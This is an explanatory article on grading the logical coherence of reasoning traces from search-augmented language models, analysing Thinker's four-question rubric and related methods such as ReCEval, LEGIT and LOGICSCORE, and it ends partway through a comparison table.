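# Rubric grading of logical coherence in the reasoning of AI systems that search

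## What is graded: reasoning traces that include searches

Rubric grading of logical coherence is a way to evaluate AI systems that answer questions using a language model connected to a search engine. While answering, such a system produces a reasoning trace, a written record of its steps, its searches, the passages they returned and the conclusions it drew from them. A grader scores the trace against a rubric, a fixed list of criteria for how logically coherent the reasoning is. These scores supplement the usual check of whether the final answer is correct.

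The clearest example is *Thinker* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group and two universities. They trained a model to break a question into parts before searching, and used a rubric of four questions to compare its reasoning traces with those of two rival models.

### How a model answers by searching

A language model without search answers from what it learned in training. Its knowledge of specialised subjects is often limited, and it may invent facts to fill the gaps. The simplest remedy is to run one search on the question and give the model the results. This often fails for multi-hop questions, which require several facts, some of which can be looked up only after others are found. Developers therefore let the model search repeatedly. According to *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025),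 the methods IRCoT and ReAct do this through prompting alone, while more recent work trains the model to do it.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the full loop. The model first writes some reasoning. If it lacks a fact, it writes a query between opening and closing search markers. At the closing marker, a program interrupts the model, sends the query to the search engine and adds the returned passages to the text, also between markers. The model then resumes reasoning and writes either another query or an answer. The loop ends when the model writes an answer or reaches a fixed limit on actions. If the model stops without writing a query or an answer, the program inserts a line prompting it to rethink.

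A finished trace mixes the model's own words with text from the search engine. Jin and colleagues train the model only on the words it generated.

Xu and colleagues add a planning stage before the loop, in which their model splits the question into smaller sub-problems. For each one, the model first tries to answer from memory and skips the search if its answer passes two confidence tests, so the trace contains no passages for some sub-problems.

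Their standard example is a comparison. Which film has the director who died first: the American musical comedy *Hit Parade of 1947* or the Bollywood film *Khiladi 420*? The plan has five sub-problems:

1. Who directed *Hit Parade of 1947*?
2. When did #1 die?
3. Who directed *Khiladi 420*?
4. When did #3 die?
5. Given #2 and #4, which film's director died first?

The sign #1 stands for the answer to sub-problem 1. It marks a dependency, which means that one sub-problem needs another's answer. Sub-problem 2 depends on 1, 4 depends on 3, and 5 depends on both 2 and 4.

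For sub-problem 1, the model searches for the director of *Hit Parade of 1947* and finds the name Frank McDonald in a passage. It records the name, which it needs to write the next query. If the passages say McDonald died in 1980, and the same two steps for *Khiladi 420* lead to 2017, the model can solve sub-problem 5 by comparing the years without another search, and the answer is *Hit Parade of 1947*.

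Traces are often less smooth than this. In a training example from Xu and colleagues, the question is which American football team "the honey badger" plays for. The model searched for the nickname and retrieved a passage about Tyrann Mathieu, a safety for the Houston Texans. It identified the nickname as Mathieu's and then searched for his team, although the passage had just named it. The new search returned an account of Mathieu's interception in a game against Jacksonville. The printed part of that account does not mention the Texans, but the model still answered "Houston Texans".

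### Why the final answer is not enough

The usual score for question answering is exact match, the share of final answers identical to the reference answer after simple normalisation, such as ignoring capital letters. Jin and colleagues also use it as the training reward:

r(x, y) = EM(a_pred, a_gold)

Here x is the question, y is the whole trace, a_pred is the answer extracted from the trace, and a_gold is the reference answer. Nothing between the question and the answer affects the reward.

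A right answer can follow from wrong steps. Suppose the model misidentifies the director of *Hit Parade of 1947* as a man who died in 1995. Since 1995 still comes before 2017, the model picks the right film. A model that guessed between the two films would be right half the time. Test sets also contain shortcuts. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) cites earlier findings that many supposed multi-hop questions do not require multi-hop reasoning. The same problem occurs in mathematics, where a focus on final results can mask logical errors and unnecessary steps, according to *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*.

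A worked example in *Thinker* illustrates the difficulty, apparently by accident. The problem is to find the total that a man fraudulently spent in five purchases with a credit card he found. One step miscopies a purchase of 1,035.2 yuan as 1,035.3. The next gives the total as 4,989.40 yuan, but the final line gives 4,894.40, which is the correct sum of the miscopied figures and a tenth of a yuan above the true total. These may be misprints rather than the model's own errors. Still, someone who checked only the last line would find a trivial discrepancy and miss an intermediate total that was wrong by nearly a hundred yuan.

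The steps also matter for practical reasons. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy alone does little to show developers why a model succeeds or fails on a given problem. They add that when software acts on intermediate results, one wrong step can do damage even if the final answer is correct. Xu and colleagues point to medicine, law and finance, where people may need to audit how a system reached its conclusion.

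### Rubrics and judges

A rubric is a set of criteria with rules for scoring each one, and the grader applies the same criteria and rules to every trace. The grader, or judge, can be a person or a language model. A language-model judge receives the trace and the criteria and returns a verdict on each criterion. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as the judge.

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) report in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, that such judges can assess many different properties of a trace, with or without special training. They require more computation, because the judge usually writes out its reasons. Nwadike and colleagues regard rubric judging as a fallback for cases where no mechanical check exists, and as weaker evidence than such a check. In the film example, a program can confirm that 1980 comes before 2017, but a judge has to decide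 whether the five sub-problems are easy to follow. Sun, Zuo and colleagues warn in *FACT-E* that a model evaluating its own reasoning may confidently endorse it as coherent when one step does not follow from another.

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to score traces without a reference solution. It used automatic measures of faults such as repetition, contradiction and departure from the source text. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) scored each step on whether it is a correct inference and whether it adds information that helps reach the answer, then rated the trace by its weakest step.

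These tools have done poorly in later tests. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) compared several automatic scores with human ratings on four sets of traces, using Somers' D, a rank correlation on which 1 means perfect agreement in ordering and 0 means no association. ReCEval reached 0.26 on one set and stayed close to zero on the other three. A language-model judge never exceeded 0.08. The paper's own method did better, at 0.17 to 0.34, but this is still far from close agreement. None of the four sets was built around live search, so the results apply only loosely to search traces.

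### Four properties of a step

One difficulty is that "good reasoning" covers several things. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in use into four groups, and each can be illustrated by a failing step in an answer to the film question.

A step is grounded if it agrees with the question and the retrieved evidence. If the passage gives 1980 as the year McDonald died and the model writes 1908, the step is ungrounded. The later version of the survey puts groundedness under factuality, a broader category that also covers facts the model supplies from memory.

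A step is valid if it is logically or computationally correct given what precedes it. A model that has recorded McDonald's death in 1980 and the death of the director of *Khiladi 420* in 2017 makes an invalid step if it concludes that the director died first. A step can be valid even if its premises are false. If the model had misread 1980 as 1908, its conclusion that McDonald died before 2017 would still be valid. Some researchers require that earlier steps entail the new one, while others require only that nothing earlier contradicts it.

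Step coherence, which the survey calls coherence, concerns whether the trace has already established everything a step needs. If the model compares the two directors' dates of death after looking up only one of them, that step is incoherent even if the comparison is correct. Shuffling the steps of a sound trace produces the same kind of failure, even though each step still follows from the question and evidence as a whole. Lee and Hockenmaier consider coherence the most subjective of the four because people disagree about what a writer may leave unstated. For example, one group of annotators marked it as necessary to state that a part of something is present in that thing, while another group marked it as unnecessary.

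Utility is how much a step contributes to reaching the correct answer. The fact that *Hit Parade of 1947* runs 90 minutes is true and well sourced, but looking it up doesn't help answer the question. One way to measure utility is to check whether a step belongs to a known solution. Another is to have the model continue from that step many times and count how often it reaches the correct answer, which requires no human labels for the steps.

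A step can fail on several criteria, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing another. In particular, a step can be useful without being valid, because models sometimes take a logically wrong step and still reach the right answer. Similarly, the film trace with the wrong director reaches the correct film from a false premise.

### Faithfulness

All four properties concern the text of the trace. Faithfulness, by contrast, is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. A model might choose *Hit Parade of 1947* because the older film seems like a safer guess, then write a flawless comparison of dates that played no part in the choice. A trace can also accurately reflect a mistaken process.

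Nwadike and colleagues propose testing faithfulness by intervention. If the model depends on a step, changing that step should change the answer predictably. For example, one could replace 1980 with 2019 in the trace and let the model finish. If it still answers *Hit Parade of 1947*, the recorded comparison is weak evidence of how it decided.

"Faithfulness" has other meanings in this literature. The "faithfulness" scores in ROSCOE measure groundedness, or how closely the steps match the source text. Lee and Hockenmaier use "unfaithful reasoning" to mean invalid steps that still lead to the right answer.

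### What "logical coherence" covers in the four-question rubric

Xu and colleagues ask four questions under the heading of logical coherence and rigor: whether the breakdown into sub-problems has a clear structure, whether the model solves the sub-problems in order, whether they are of similar size, and whether the retrieved passages can answer them. Only the question about order comes close to step coherence. The others concern how tidy the structure is and whether the search succeeded.

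A trace can do well on step coherence and badly on the rubric. Suppose the model merges sub-problems 1 and 2 into "When did the director of *Hit Parade of 1947* die?" but keeps 3 and 4 separate. Every step still has the inputs it needs, but the sub-problems are now of unequal size, so a strict judge would lower the score. Or suppose the search for McDonald's death returns only passages about other people of the same name. Step coherence is intact because the model had established the name before it sent the query, but the trace fails on retrieval, and the search engine may be as much at fault as the model.

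The heading is broad, but it leaves out some serious errors. Suppose a model follows the five-step plan exactly, retrieves the passage that gives 1980, and writes down 2020. The structure is clear, the order is right, the sub-problems are of similar size, and the passage contains the answer. Read literally, the four questions give the judge no reason to deduct points, even though the model then names the wrong film.

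## The four-question rubric and its published results

In the published results, Thinker scores higher than two other models on all four questions, with an overall score of 0.904 against 0.705 and 0.638. The significance of this lead depends on how Thinker produces its traces, because its training format builds in much of what earns a high score on the questions.

### How Thinker produces a trace

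Xu and colleagues made Thinker by fine-tuning (further training) Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 71,000 worked examples, all written by language models. A large Qwen model worked through questions from two public collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and an automatic filter removed poor results. HotpotQA consists of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, and Xu and colleagues later applied the rubric to traces from its test set.

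In these examples, the model writes its whole plan at the start. It writes each sub-problem as both a plain sentence and an equivalent formal expression. Each expression uses one of four functions. Retrieval looks up a fact, Math calculates, Deduce draws a conclusion from earlier results, and Output gives the answer. A Retrieval expression contains a subject, a relation and an object. For "Who directed *Hit Parade of 1947*?", these are the film, the relation "director" and a variable for the unknown person. The next expression, about the director's date of death, takes that variable as its subject, which makes its dependence on the first expression explicit.

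A program then gives the model one sub-problem at a time, and the model tries to answer from memory. In the authors' diagram of the film question, it guesses that Mary Loos directed *Hit Parade of 1947*. Two tests decide whether the guess stands. In one, the model reviews its own answer, and here it wrongly approves Mary Loos. The other uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens, or pieces of text, in its answer:

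C = min{p(y_1 | x), p(y_2 | x, y_1), …, p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))}

Here x is the sub-problem, y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the answer, and C is the probability of the least likely token. With an average, the high probabilities of easy words such as "the" would hide one doubtful name. The answer passes if C is at least 0.95. The answer "Mary Loos" fails, so the model searches. The first search returns passages about *Hit Parade of 1941* and other similar titles, so the model rewords its query and finds Frank McDonald.

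The comparison systems are Search-R1, built by Jin and colleagues, and ReSearch, which works similarly. Both were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and training makes the behavior that led to high-reward answers more likely.

### The four questions

Xu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning does little to constrain how a model solves a problem. They list four typical faults in the resulting traces: unclear hierarchy, interleaved solving, inconsistent granularity and inefficient search. Their rubric has one question for each fault:

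1. Hierarchy: is the breakdown into sub-problems "logically structured and easy to follow"?
2. Order, which they call interleaved solving: does the model solve the sub-problems in sequence, or does it jump between steps?
3. Granularity: are the sub-problems similar in complexity or scope, or does the model mix simple tasks with complex ones?
4. Answerability, which they call search efficiency: can the retrieved passages directly answer the sub-problems?

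An invented trace for the film question shows how all four faults might occur together. The model first searches for the whole question, and no passage answers it. It then looks up the director of *Khiladi 420*, switches to *Hit Parade of 1947*, finds McDonald and his date of death, and returns to *Khiladi 420* for its director's date of death. The first search covers five sub-problems, while each later search covers one. Because the model never writes a plan, a reader has to work out which part of the question each search was for.

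Two of the rubric's labels are misleading. "Interleaved solving" is the name of a fault, yet a higher score is better. "Search efficiency" depends only on whether the passages contain the answers, not on how many searches were wasted, so a model that ran the same successful search three times could pass.

Xu and colleagues published the paper in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. That version includes the scores, but the wording of the questions is only in an appendix to the preprint.

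### The scores

GPT-4 graded the three models' traces on the HotpotQA test set, with these results:

| Criterion | Search-R1 | ReSearch | Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 0.813 | 0.872 | 0.975 |
| Order | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.989 |
| Granularity | 0.852 | 0.877 | 0.955 |
| Answerability | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.958 |
| Overall | 0.638 | 0.705 | 0.904 |

Thinker leads in every row, but its margins vary widely. All three models score above 0.95 on order, so that question hardly separates them. Hierarchy and granularity separate them most, together making up about three-quarters of Thinker's total lead across the four criteria over either Search-R1 or ReSearch.

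The overall gap between Thinker and ReSearch is unlikely to be due to chance. The authors don't give the number of traces, but scores such as 0.813 and 0.967 can't be pass rates on only 100 traces. Even with 100 per model, the gap would be more than three times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

Differences in training data and retrieval explain little of Thinker's lead. Thinker and Search-R1 were both trained on questions from HotpotQA, yet Search-R1 scored lowest on every criterion. ReSearch was trained on a different dataset, MuSiQue. It received five passages per search while the others received three, which should have helped it on answerability, but it still scored below Thinker on that criterion.

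### What "Overall" probably measures

Xu and colleagues do not define the overall score. For all three models, it is lower than the lowest of the four scores, so it can't be their mean or any other weighted average of them.

The numbers do fit another reading, in which "Overall" is the share of traces that pass all four criteria. At the published rates, 1,000 Search-R1 traces would have 187 failures on hierarchy, 45 on order, 148 on granularity and 97 on answerability, or 477 in total. If every failure fell on a different trace, 523 traces, or 52.3%, would pass all four criteria. This is the lowest possible share, and it equals the sum of the four scores minus 3. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, only the 187 traces with a poor hierarchy would fail, and the share would equal the lowest of the four scores. If the failures were independent, the share would equal the product of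 the four scores.

| | Search-R1 | ReSearch | Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four scores | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.969 |
| Lowest of the four scores | 0.813 | 0.872 | 0.955 |
| Published "Overall" | 0.638 | 0.705 | 0.904 |
| Product of the four scores | 0.597 | 0.682 | 0.882 |
| Sum of the four scores minus 3 | 0.523 | 0.638 | 0.877 |

Each published figure lies within the possible range and slightly above the product, as expected if a trace that fails one criterion is somewhat more likely to fail another. This is plausible, since a model that plans badly may well produce both a muddled hierarchy and sub-problems of uneven size. A judge who dislikes a trace might also mark it down on several questions.

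This is an inference. GPT-4 might have given a separate fifth verdict that happened to fall in the same range. The four scores might also be averages of graded marks rather than pass rates, although the paper calls them "accuracy", which suggests pass-or-fail marking.

If the inference is right, the overall score magnifies modest differences. Thinker's mean is 0.059 above ReSearch's, but its overall score is 0.199 higher because one failure excludes a trace. The arithmetic also implies that most excluded traces failed only one criterion. For Search-R1, 362 traces had 477 failures between them, so at least 247 of those traces failed exactly one criterion. That minimum share is higher for the other two models.

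### What the authors left out

Repeating the evaluation would require the prompt given to GPT-4, which Xu and colleagues do not publish. They also do not specify which version of GPT-4 they used. The setup instructions on the project's code page, OpenSPG's *KAG-Thinker*, cover training and question answering but not grading.

They also give no scoring anchors, meaning descriptions or examples of what earns each score. The film plan contains four lookups and one comparison of dates, and without an anchor, GPT-4 had to decide whether that counts as consistent granularity. Anchors would matter for answerability too, because Thinker sometimes answers from memory and leaves the judge no passages to assess. This is fairly common, as the confidence tests cut searches by 16.0% on TriviaQA and 17.8% on Bamboogle, two other test sets. The score would depend on whether the judge passed, failed or ignored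 the sub-problems answered from memory.

The paper also doesn't specify which size of Thinker the rubric scores describe. Thinker was tested with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The scores are probably for the 7-billion version, since the paper discusses that one in detail just before presenting them.

The paper reports no human check of the four criteria, but the authors did compare human judgments with those of a different tool, the automatic filter that selected Thinker's training examples. The filter covers six properties: security, accuracy, relevance, logic, fluency and emotion. In a sample of good examples, its verdict on logic was right for 70 of 72 medical cases and all 96 legal ones. It was less accurate on bad examples, which a filter is meant to remove, and was right for 25 of 31 medical cases and 43 of 50 legal ones. Its "logic" criterion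 covers contradictions, faulty deductions and confused timelines, so it is closer to validity than to anything in the four-question rubric. These results don't show whether GPT-4's grades on HotpotQA are reliable, because those grades involved other criteria and other material.

A process rubric is supposed to avoid assuming that a correct final answer means the steps behind it were correct, but the authors assume this when they measure how often Thinker was right to skip a search. They counted every skip as correct if the final answer was correct. Under this rule, the wrong director in the earlier film example would count as correct. The rule helped produce an accuracy of 96.9% on TriviaQA. For questions with wrong final answers, where two other language models checked the skipped sub-problems, the accuracy was 79.4%.

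Some comparisons that would help explain Thinker's lead are also missing. The authors removed some of Thinker's parts one at a time, but reported only the effect on exact match. They never removed the planning stage, the part most likely to affect hierarchy and granularity. They also trained Thinker further with reinforcement learning and concluded that this preserved its logical consistency, but the published scores do not include that version. The reward for this training depended only on the output's format and the final answer's overlap with the reference, so it would not have penalised a loss of coherence within the format.

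### The circularity objection

Thinker learned from examples in a format that scores well on the rubric. Its planning instructions call for numbered sub-problems with marked dependencies, which makes the hierarchy easy to follow. Each Retrieval expression holds one relation, which keeps lookups similar in size. In the training examples, the model also checks whether the passages are sufficient and searches again if they aren't, which should raise answerability. Xu and colleagues present coherent problem-solving and consistent granularity as benefits of how Thinker divides a question.

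Thinker's score for order may be due more to the surrounding program than to the model. In the published training examples, the program presents sub-problem 1, waits for the answer, inserts it into sub-problem 2 and then presents that, so Thinker has little opportunity to work on sub-problem 4 before sub-problem 2. Search-R1 and ReSearch have no program that enforces order, yet they score 0.955 and 0.967.

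The choice of criteria adds to the problem, because the four questions correspond exactly to the four faults that the authors attribute to models trained by reinforcement learning. The authors built their own model to avoid those faults, so it was likely to score best. GPT-4 could probably also tell the models apart, since a numbered plan looks very different from a free-form trace.

Fine-tuning can fail, so a developer who wants traces in this format can still use the scores to check how often the model produces them. If the reading of "Overall" above is correct, about one Thinker trace in ten still falls short. But the scores can't establish that Thinker reasons better than ReSearch independently of format. One way to test this would be to rewrite ReSearch's traces as numbered plans, keep every search and conclusion unchanged, and have GPT-4 grade them again. If ReSearch's scores rose sharply,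 that would mean much of the original gap came from layout.

One of Thinker's own training examples, which OpenSPG prints in full on the code page, has a tidy format but contains much poor reasoning. The task is to find the birth year of the field marshal whom Ernst John von Freyend served as adjutant during the Second World War. The plan has two lookups, one for the field marshal's name and one for his date of birth, followed by an output step.

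The first search shows that Freyend was adjutant to Wilhelm Keitel. The model then runs an unnecessary search on who Keitel was, which happens to return his date of birth, 22 September 1882. It then describes Keitel as Freyend's adjutant, which reverses the relationship, and gives Keitel's date of birth from memory as 10 January 1882. Its review labels this date correct, but it searches anyway on the grounds that the question asks for a "time" of birth and a date is not a time. The new passages again give 22 September 1882, and the model reports that date correctly. It then runs another unnecessary search for the same date, and its final answer is 1882.

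A judge could reasonably pass this trace on all four questions. The plan is clear, the model follows it in order, the two lookups are about the same size, and the retrieved passages answer both. But the trace contains a reversed relationship, a false date that the model approved, and a muddled reason for checking it. Exact match would also miss these errors, even if the model had kept the false date, because the year was right.

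### The case for auditable structure

Xu and colleagues' best reply to the circularity objection is that structure is valuable in itself. They argue that reinforcement learning leaves a model to find its own way to the answer, which makes its reasoning hard to predict or customise, and that this is a particular problem in professional fields where people may need to audit the reasoning. If the aim is a trace that an auditor can follow, a rubric that rewards such traces measures the right thing, even if one model was trained to produce them.

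An earlier report by much of the same team, *KAG-Thinker* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), adds that a system should solve the same problem in the same way each time. The team ran each question twice with different random settings and had a language model judge whether the two solution processes were consistent. When Thinker planned for KAG, Ant Group's existing question-answering system, consistency improved by an average of 17.9% over KAG with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7.6% over KAG with a 72-billion-parameter one. Predictable reasoning is easier to audit, although a system can repeat the same mistake every time.

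A medical example in *KAG-Thinker* shows what an auditor might gain. A three-year-old boy weighing 16 kg has second-degree burns on both legs and his buttocks, and the question is how much colloid, one of two types of replacement fluid, he should receive in the first 24 hours. The model divides this into six sub-problems, including the fluid formula, the burned share of a child's body surface, and the proportion of colloid. It calculates the burned area as 46 − (12 − 3) = 37% and the colloid as 16 × 37 × 1 = 592 ml, then chooses the nearest option, 600 ml.

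Because each number has its own place in the trace, a reader can find a conflict between two of the answers. The answer to the second sub-problem gives a child 1.5 ml of fluid per kilogram for each per cent of burned skin, plus a baseline amount. The answer to the fifth gives 2.0 ml, half of it colloid, and the final calculation uses this figure. With 1.5 ml, half of it still colloid, the colloid would come to 444 ml. The trace doesn't mention the discrepancy, but a doctor could spot it by comparing two lines and decide which formula applies. In a free-form trace, the two figures might be harder to find in long paragraphs.

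A readable plan can also be wrong from the start. *KAG-Thinker* acknowledges that its 7-billion-parameter model has limited ability to break down complex questions. The paper's example asks for the paternal grandmother of John III, Duke of Cleves, and the paper says that answering it requires finding John's mother and then her mother. Those steps lead to his maternal grandmother. The plan is short and orderly, with steps of similar size, but a reader who compares it with the question can see that it answers a different one.

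So far, the evidence that structure helps auditors consists of examples like these. The medical experiments in both papers measured accuracy on 300 exam questions. A more direct test would be to plant errors in structured and free-form traces, give both kinds to doctors, and compare how many errors they find and how long they take.

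## Hierarchy: whether the sub-problems add up to the question

The hierarchy question in the Thinker rubric is whether the breakdown into sub-problems is "logically structured and easy to follow". A plan is easy to follow if a reader can see what each sub-problem is for, and logically structured if solving the sub-problems would answer the original question. A judge can check the logical structure by asking whether every sub-problem serves the question, whether together they are enough to answer it, whether any is redundant, and whether each answer is passed to the step that needs it.

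### How a plan can fail

Relevance is usually the easiest part to check. *RISE* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether the directors of *Jaws* and *Casino Royale* come from the same country. "Where is Steven Spielberg from?" helps answer it, but "What is Steven Spielberg's favorite genre?" does not. A sub-problem can be on topic and still target the wrong fact. In another example from the paper, the question concerns the release year of *The Book of Eli* (2010), but the model looks up the production year (2009).

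A sub-question can be redundant even when its wording differs from an earlier one. To find out whether Muhammad Ali or Alan Turing lived longer, a model needs Ali's age when he died. Then asking how old he was when he "passed" adds no new information.

An omission is harder to notice, because there is no faulty line to point at. Here is a shortened plan for the film question:

1. Who directed *Hit Parade of 1947*?
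2. When did #1 die?
3. Who directed *Khiladi 420*?
4. Given #2 and #3, which film's director died first?

The plan is short, numbered and easy to read, but it has no step for finding when the second director died. The model would have to recall that date or guess it.

A plan can also include every necessary lookup but fail to use the result of one. If the full five-step plan ended with "Given #2 and #3", the model would find both dates of death and then compare a date with a name. In a real case, a model was asked which record label a member of The Bruce Lee Band had started. It wrote that a "Person" belongs to the band and that Mike Park runs Asian Man Records, but it never said that the person is Mike Park.

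Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, give a definition that makes most of this exact. A set of facts S is a minimal support for a conclusion G if

S ⊢ G, and S′ ⊬ G for every S′ ⊊ S

The sign ⊢ means "entails", and S′ ⊊ S means that S′ is S with at least one fact removed. The first condition is sufficiency. The second rules out irrelevant and redundant facts, since a judge could delete either kind without losing the conclusion. For the film question, one minimal support is the two directors' names and their dates of death. The definition doesn't cover how answers pass between steps, because it concerns only which facts a trace contains.

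### Grading without a reference

He and colleagues trained a small language model over several rounds on data it had generated itself. To see whether its plans were improving, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a question and two breakdowns of it from successive rounds. GPT-4o scored each breakdown from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on four dimensions, then named a winner or declared a tie:

- Conciseness: does it avoid redundancy while still being comprehensive?
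- Rationality: are the sub-problems closely related to the original problem?
- Sequencing: is their order logical?
- Goal orientation: do they stay aligned with the aim of the main question?

GPT-4o rated the newer version the better of two plans each time, but both plans could be missing the same branch.

The conciseness score is hard to interpret because it combines brevity and completeness, which can conflict. The four-line film plan is shorter than the complete one, so a judge might reward it for brevity or mark it down for the gap, and a score of 3 wouldn't show which. The prompt also mixes in readability by mentioning whether the explanation is "clear and straightforward" under conciseness and whether the order is "easy to follow" under sequencing.

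GPT-4o had no list of necessary sub-problems, so it had to notice any omission on its own. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that judges do this reliably. They grade long research reports separately on organisation, ease of understanding and support for the conclusions, and argue that a well-structured, readable report can still fail on support. They also found that superficial features such as length often influence language-model judges. The four-line film plan is much shorter than a report, but it too is well presented and lacks support.

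Checking sub-problems one at a time doesn't solve this. During training, He and colleagues' model reviews each new sub-problem and rejects it if it is redundant or irrelevant. On samples of 300 reviews from each of three datasets, its verdicts matched GPT-4o's 60 to 74% of the time after the first round and 78 to 81% after the fourth. But every line of the four-line film plan would pass such a review, because the plan's flaw shows only when the lines are considered together.

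### Grading against a reference tree

Omissions are much easier to find if the grader has a list of what the trace should contain. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, take such lists from court judgments. Their dataset, LEGIT, covers about 24,000 Korean civil and administrative cases. The model being tested receives the facts and the claim, and must predict the court's order and explain its reasoning.

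To make the rubric, another language model converts each judgment into a tree. The root contains the claim and the court's order. Each node below it is a legal issue, with a party's argument and the court's conclusion, and its children are the smaller issues it depends on. In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sue the insurer after a death. They are entitled to payment if the death was an insured accident, which had to be sudden, fortuitous and external. The death was external if an outside event such as choking caused it, rather than an existing medical condition. Lee and colleagues checked and corrected the trees for the 300 test cases themselves.

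The judge takes each issue in turn and decides whether the trace mentions it and whether it reaches the court's conclusion. The score is out of ten:

score = 5F + 2c/N + 3k/N

F is 1 if the predicted order is correct and 0 otherwise. N is the number of issues below the root, c is the number the trace covers, and k is the number it both covers and decides correctly.

Suppose the tree's four issues are the insured accident and its three conditions. A trace that gets everything right except that it never considers whether the death was fortuitous scores 5 + 1.5 + 2.25 = 8.75. The omission lowers the score by 1.25 points, and the judge can name the missing issue. A reader who didn't know insurance law might have thought the same trace was complete.

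The tree also separates two kinds of error. EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model, made what Lee and colleagues call a decomposition error by never listing the three conditions. OpenAI's o3 made a deduction error on the same case when a paramedic's report misled it into concluding that the cause of death was choking. Across the test cases, either kind of error made a model much less likely to decide the parent issue correctly.

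Two groups of lawyers applied the rubric to 44 traces and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT and Gemini judges agreed less closely with the lawyers, at 0.62 to 0.74. Lee and colleagues examined Gemini 2.0 Flash most closely and found it too lenient, because it sometimes accepted a legal concept that was only similar to the right one.

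Lee and colleagues also had language models give each trace a single score from 0 to 10, using the full judgment. The models agreed with each other less on this score than on the issue-by-issue one. Since the judgment contains everything in the tree, the models had the right answer but still needed separate, specific questions to agree more closely. This is a reason to prefer four checks on hierarchy to one overall impression.

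The LEGIT score counts only issues in the tree, so a trace that adds ten irrelevant ones loses no points. When Lee and colleagues used the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, the trained model decided more cases and issues correctly but covered fewer issues, even though the score rewards coverage. An issue that the trace covers but decides wrongly still earns 2/N, so the formula doesn't directly reward omission. Their explanation is that a wrong conclusion on a small issue does more damage to the issues above it than omitting it does, so the model learned to avoid doubtful issues.

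### Working backward from the answer

Few search questions come with a court judgment. Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LOGICSCORE*, need only the reference answer. They grade written answers with citations, which models compose from a supplied set of documents without live search. Their method treats the reasoning as a Horn rule, a statement of the form "if these facts hold, then this one does":

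F ← P_1 ∧ P_2 ∧ … ∧ P_n

F is the final answer, each P is one fact stated in the reasoning, and ∧ means "and". The method then looks for a chain of facts between the answer and the question:

1. A language model splits the reasoning into single facts.
2. The search starts from a fact that mentions the reference answer. A language model reduces this fact to a subject, a relation and an object. One of the two things it names is the answer, and the other becomes the bridge.
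3. The search moves to another fact that mentions the bridge. The other thing in that fact becomes the new bridge.
4. Step 3 repeats until the search reaches a fact that mentions the person or thing in the question, or runs out of facts. If it runs out, it tries any other starting fact.

One question asks who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. The model answers "Warner Music Group". It states that Steve Stevens played the guitar and released an album called *Atomic Playboys*, and that Warner Bros. Records is in Burbank, was founded by James Conkling, and is a subsidiary of Warner Music Group. The backward search goes from Warner Music Group to Warner Bros. Records and stops there, because none of the model's statements connects the label to Stevens or his album. The citations scored 0.9 for precision, so checking each statement against its source would have revealed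 little of the problem.

Three scores come out of this method. Completeness is 1 if the search finds a chain and 0 if it doesn't. Conciseness, which another version of the paper calls essentiality, is the share of all stated facts that belong to the chain:

conciseness = |P_min| / |P|

P_min is the set of facts in the chain and P is the set of all facts. Without a chain, conciseness is 0. If the *Top Gun* answer had added that *Atomic Playboys* came out on Warner Bros. Records, the chain would contain four of the six facts, so conciseness would be 0.67. The other two, the label's location and founder, would be surplus.

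The third score, determinateness, measures whether the stated reasoning leads to the stated answer. A language model receives only the question and the reasoning, and the score is 1 if the model reaches the stated answer. For *Top Gun*, the model answered "James Conkling", which differed from the stated answer, so the score was 0.

Yan and colleagues' most striking result is that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 92.85% precision in its citations but only 35.11% conciseness. Answers with no chain count as zero for conciseness, so the score combines missing chains with padding and doesn't show that two-thirds of what the model wrote was padding. The 35.11% figure also can't be the average of the paper's detailed results, which are all higher: 39.69% on HotpotQA, 38.98% on MuSiQue and 53.93% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

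The completeness scores, which were 78.65%, 59.21% and 85.78% on the same three datasets, roughly separate the two. Dividing conciseness by completeness gives an average conciseness of about 50%, 66% and 63% for the answers that had a chain. Gemini 3 Pro still wrote a good deal that its conclusions didn't need, but much of the low conciseness score came from missing links or wrong answers. Because the search starts from the reference answer, a model that gives a different answer will usually fail on completeness even if its reasoning is well connected.

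A chain of shared names can also link the answer to the question without proving it. Suppose a question asks in which city Frank McDonald died, and the trace shows only that he once worked in the city given as the answer. The search still succeeds, because the city leads back to McDonald. Comparison questions cause a different problem, because the answer can appear in the question itself, as *Hit Parade of 1947* does in the film question. A literal search would stop at the first fact that mentions the film, and the trace would count as complete even if the system never looked up the other director.

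Human annotators largely agreed with the method on 100 sampled answers, and their conciseness scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the automatic ones. The annotators worked from the same definitions as the program, so their agreement is evidence that the program applies those definitions correctly, but it doesn't establish that a connected chain is the right standard.

The three methods divide up the hierarchy criterion differently:

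| | He and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sub-problem serves the question | Rationality, goal orientation | Not scored | Conciseness |
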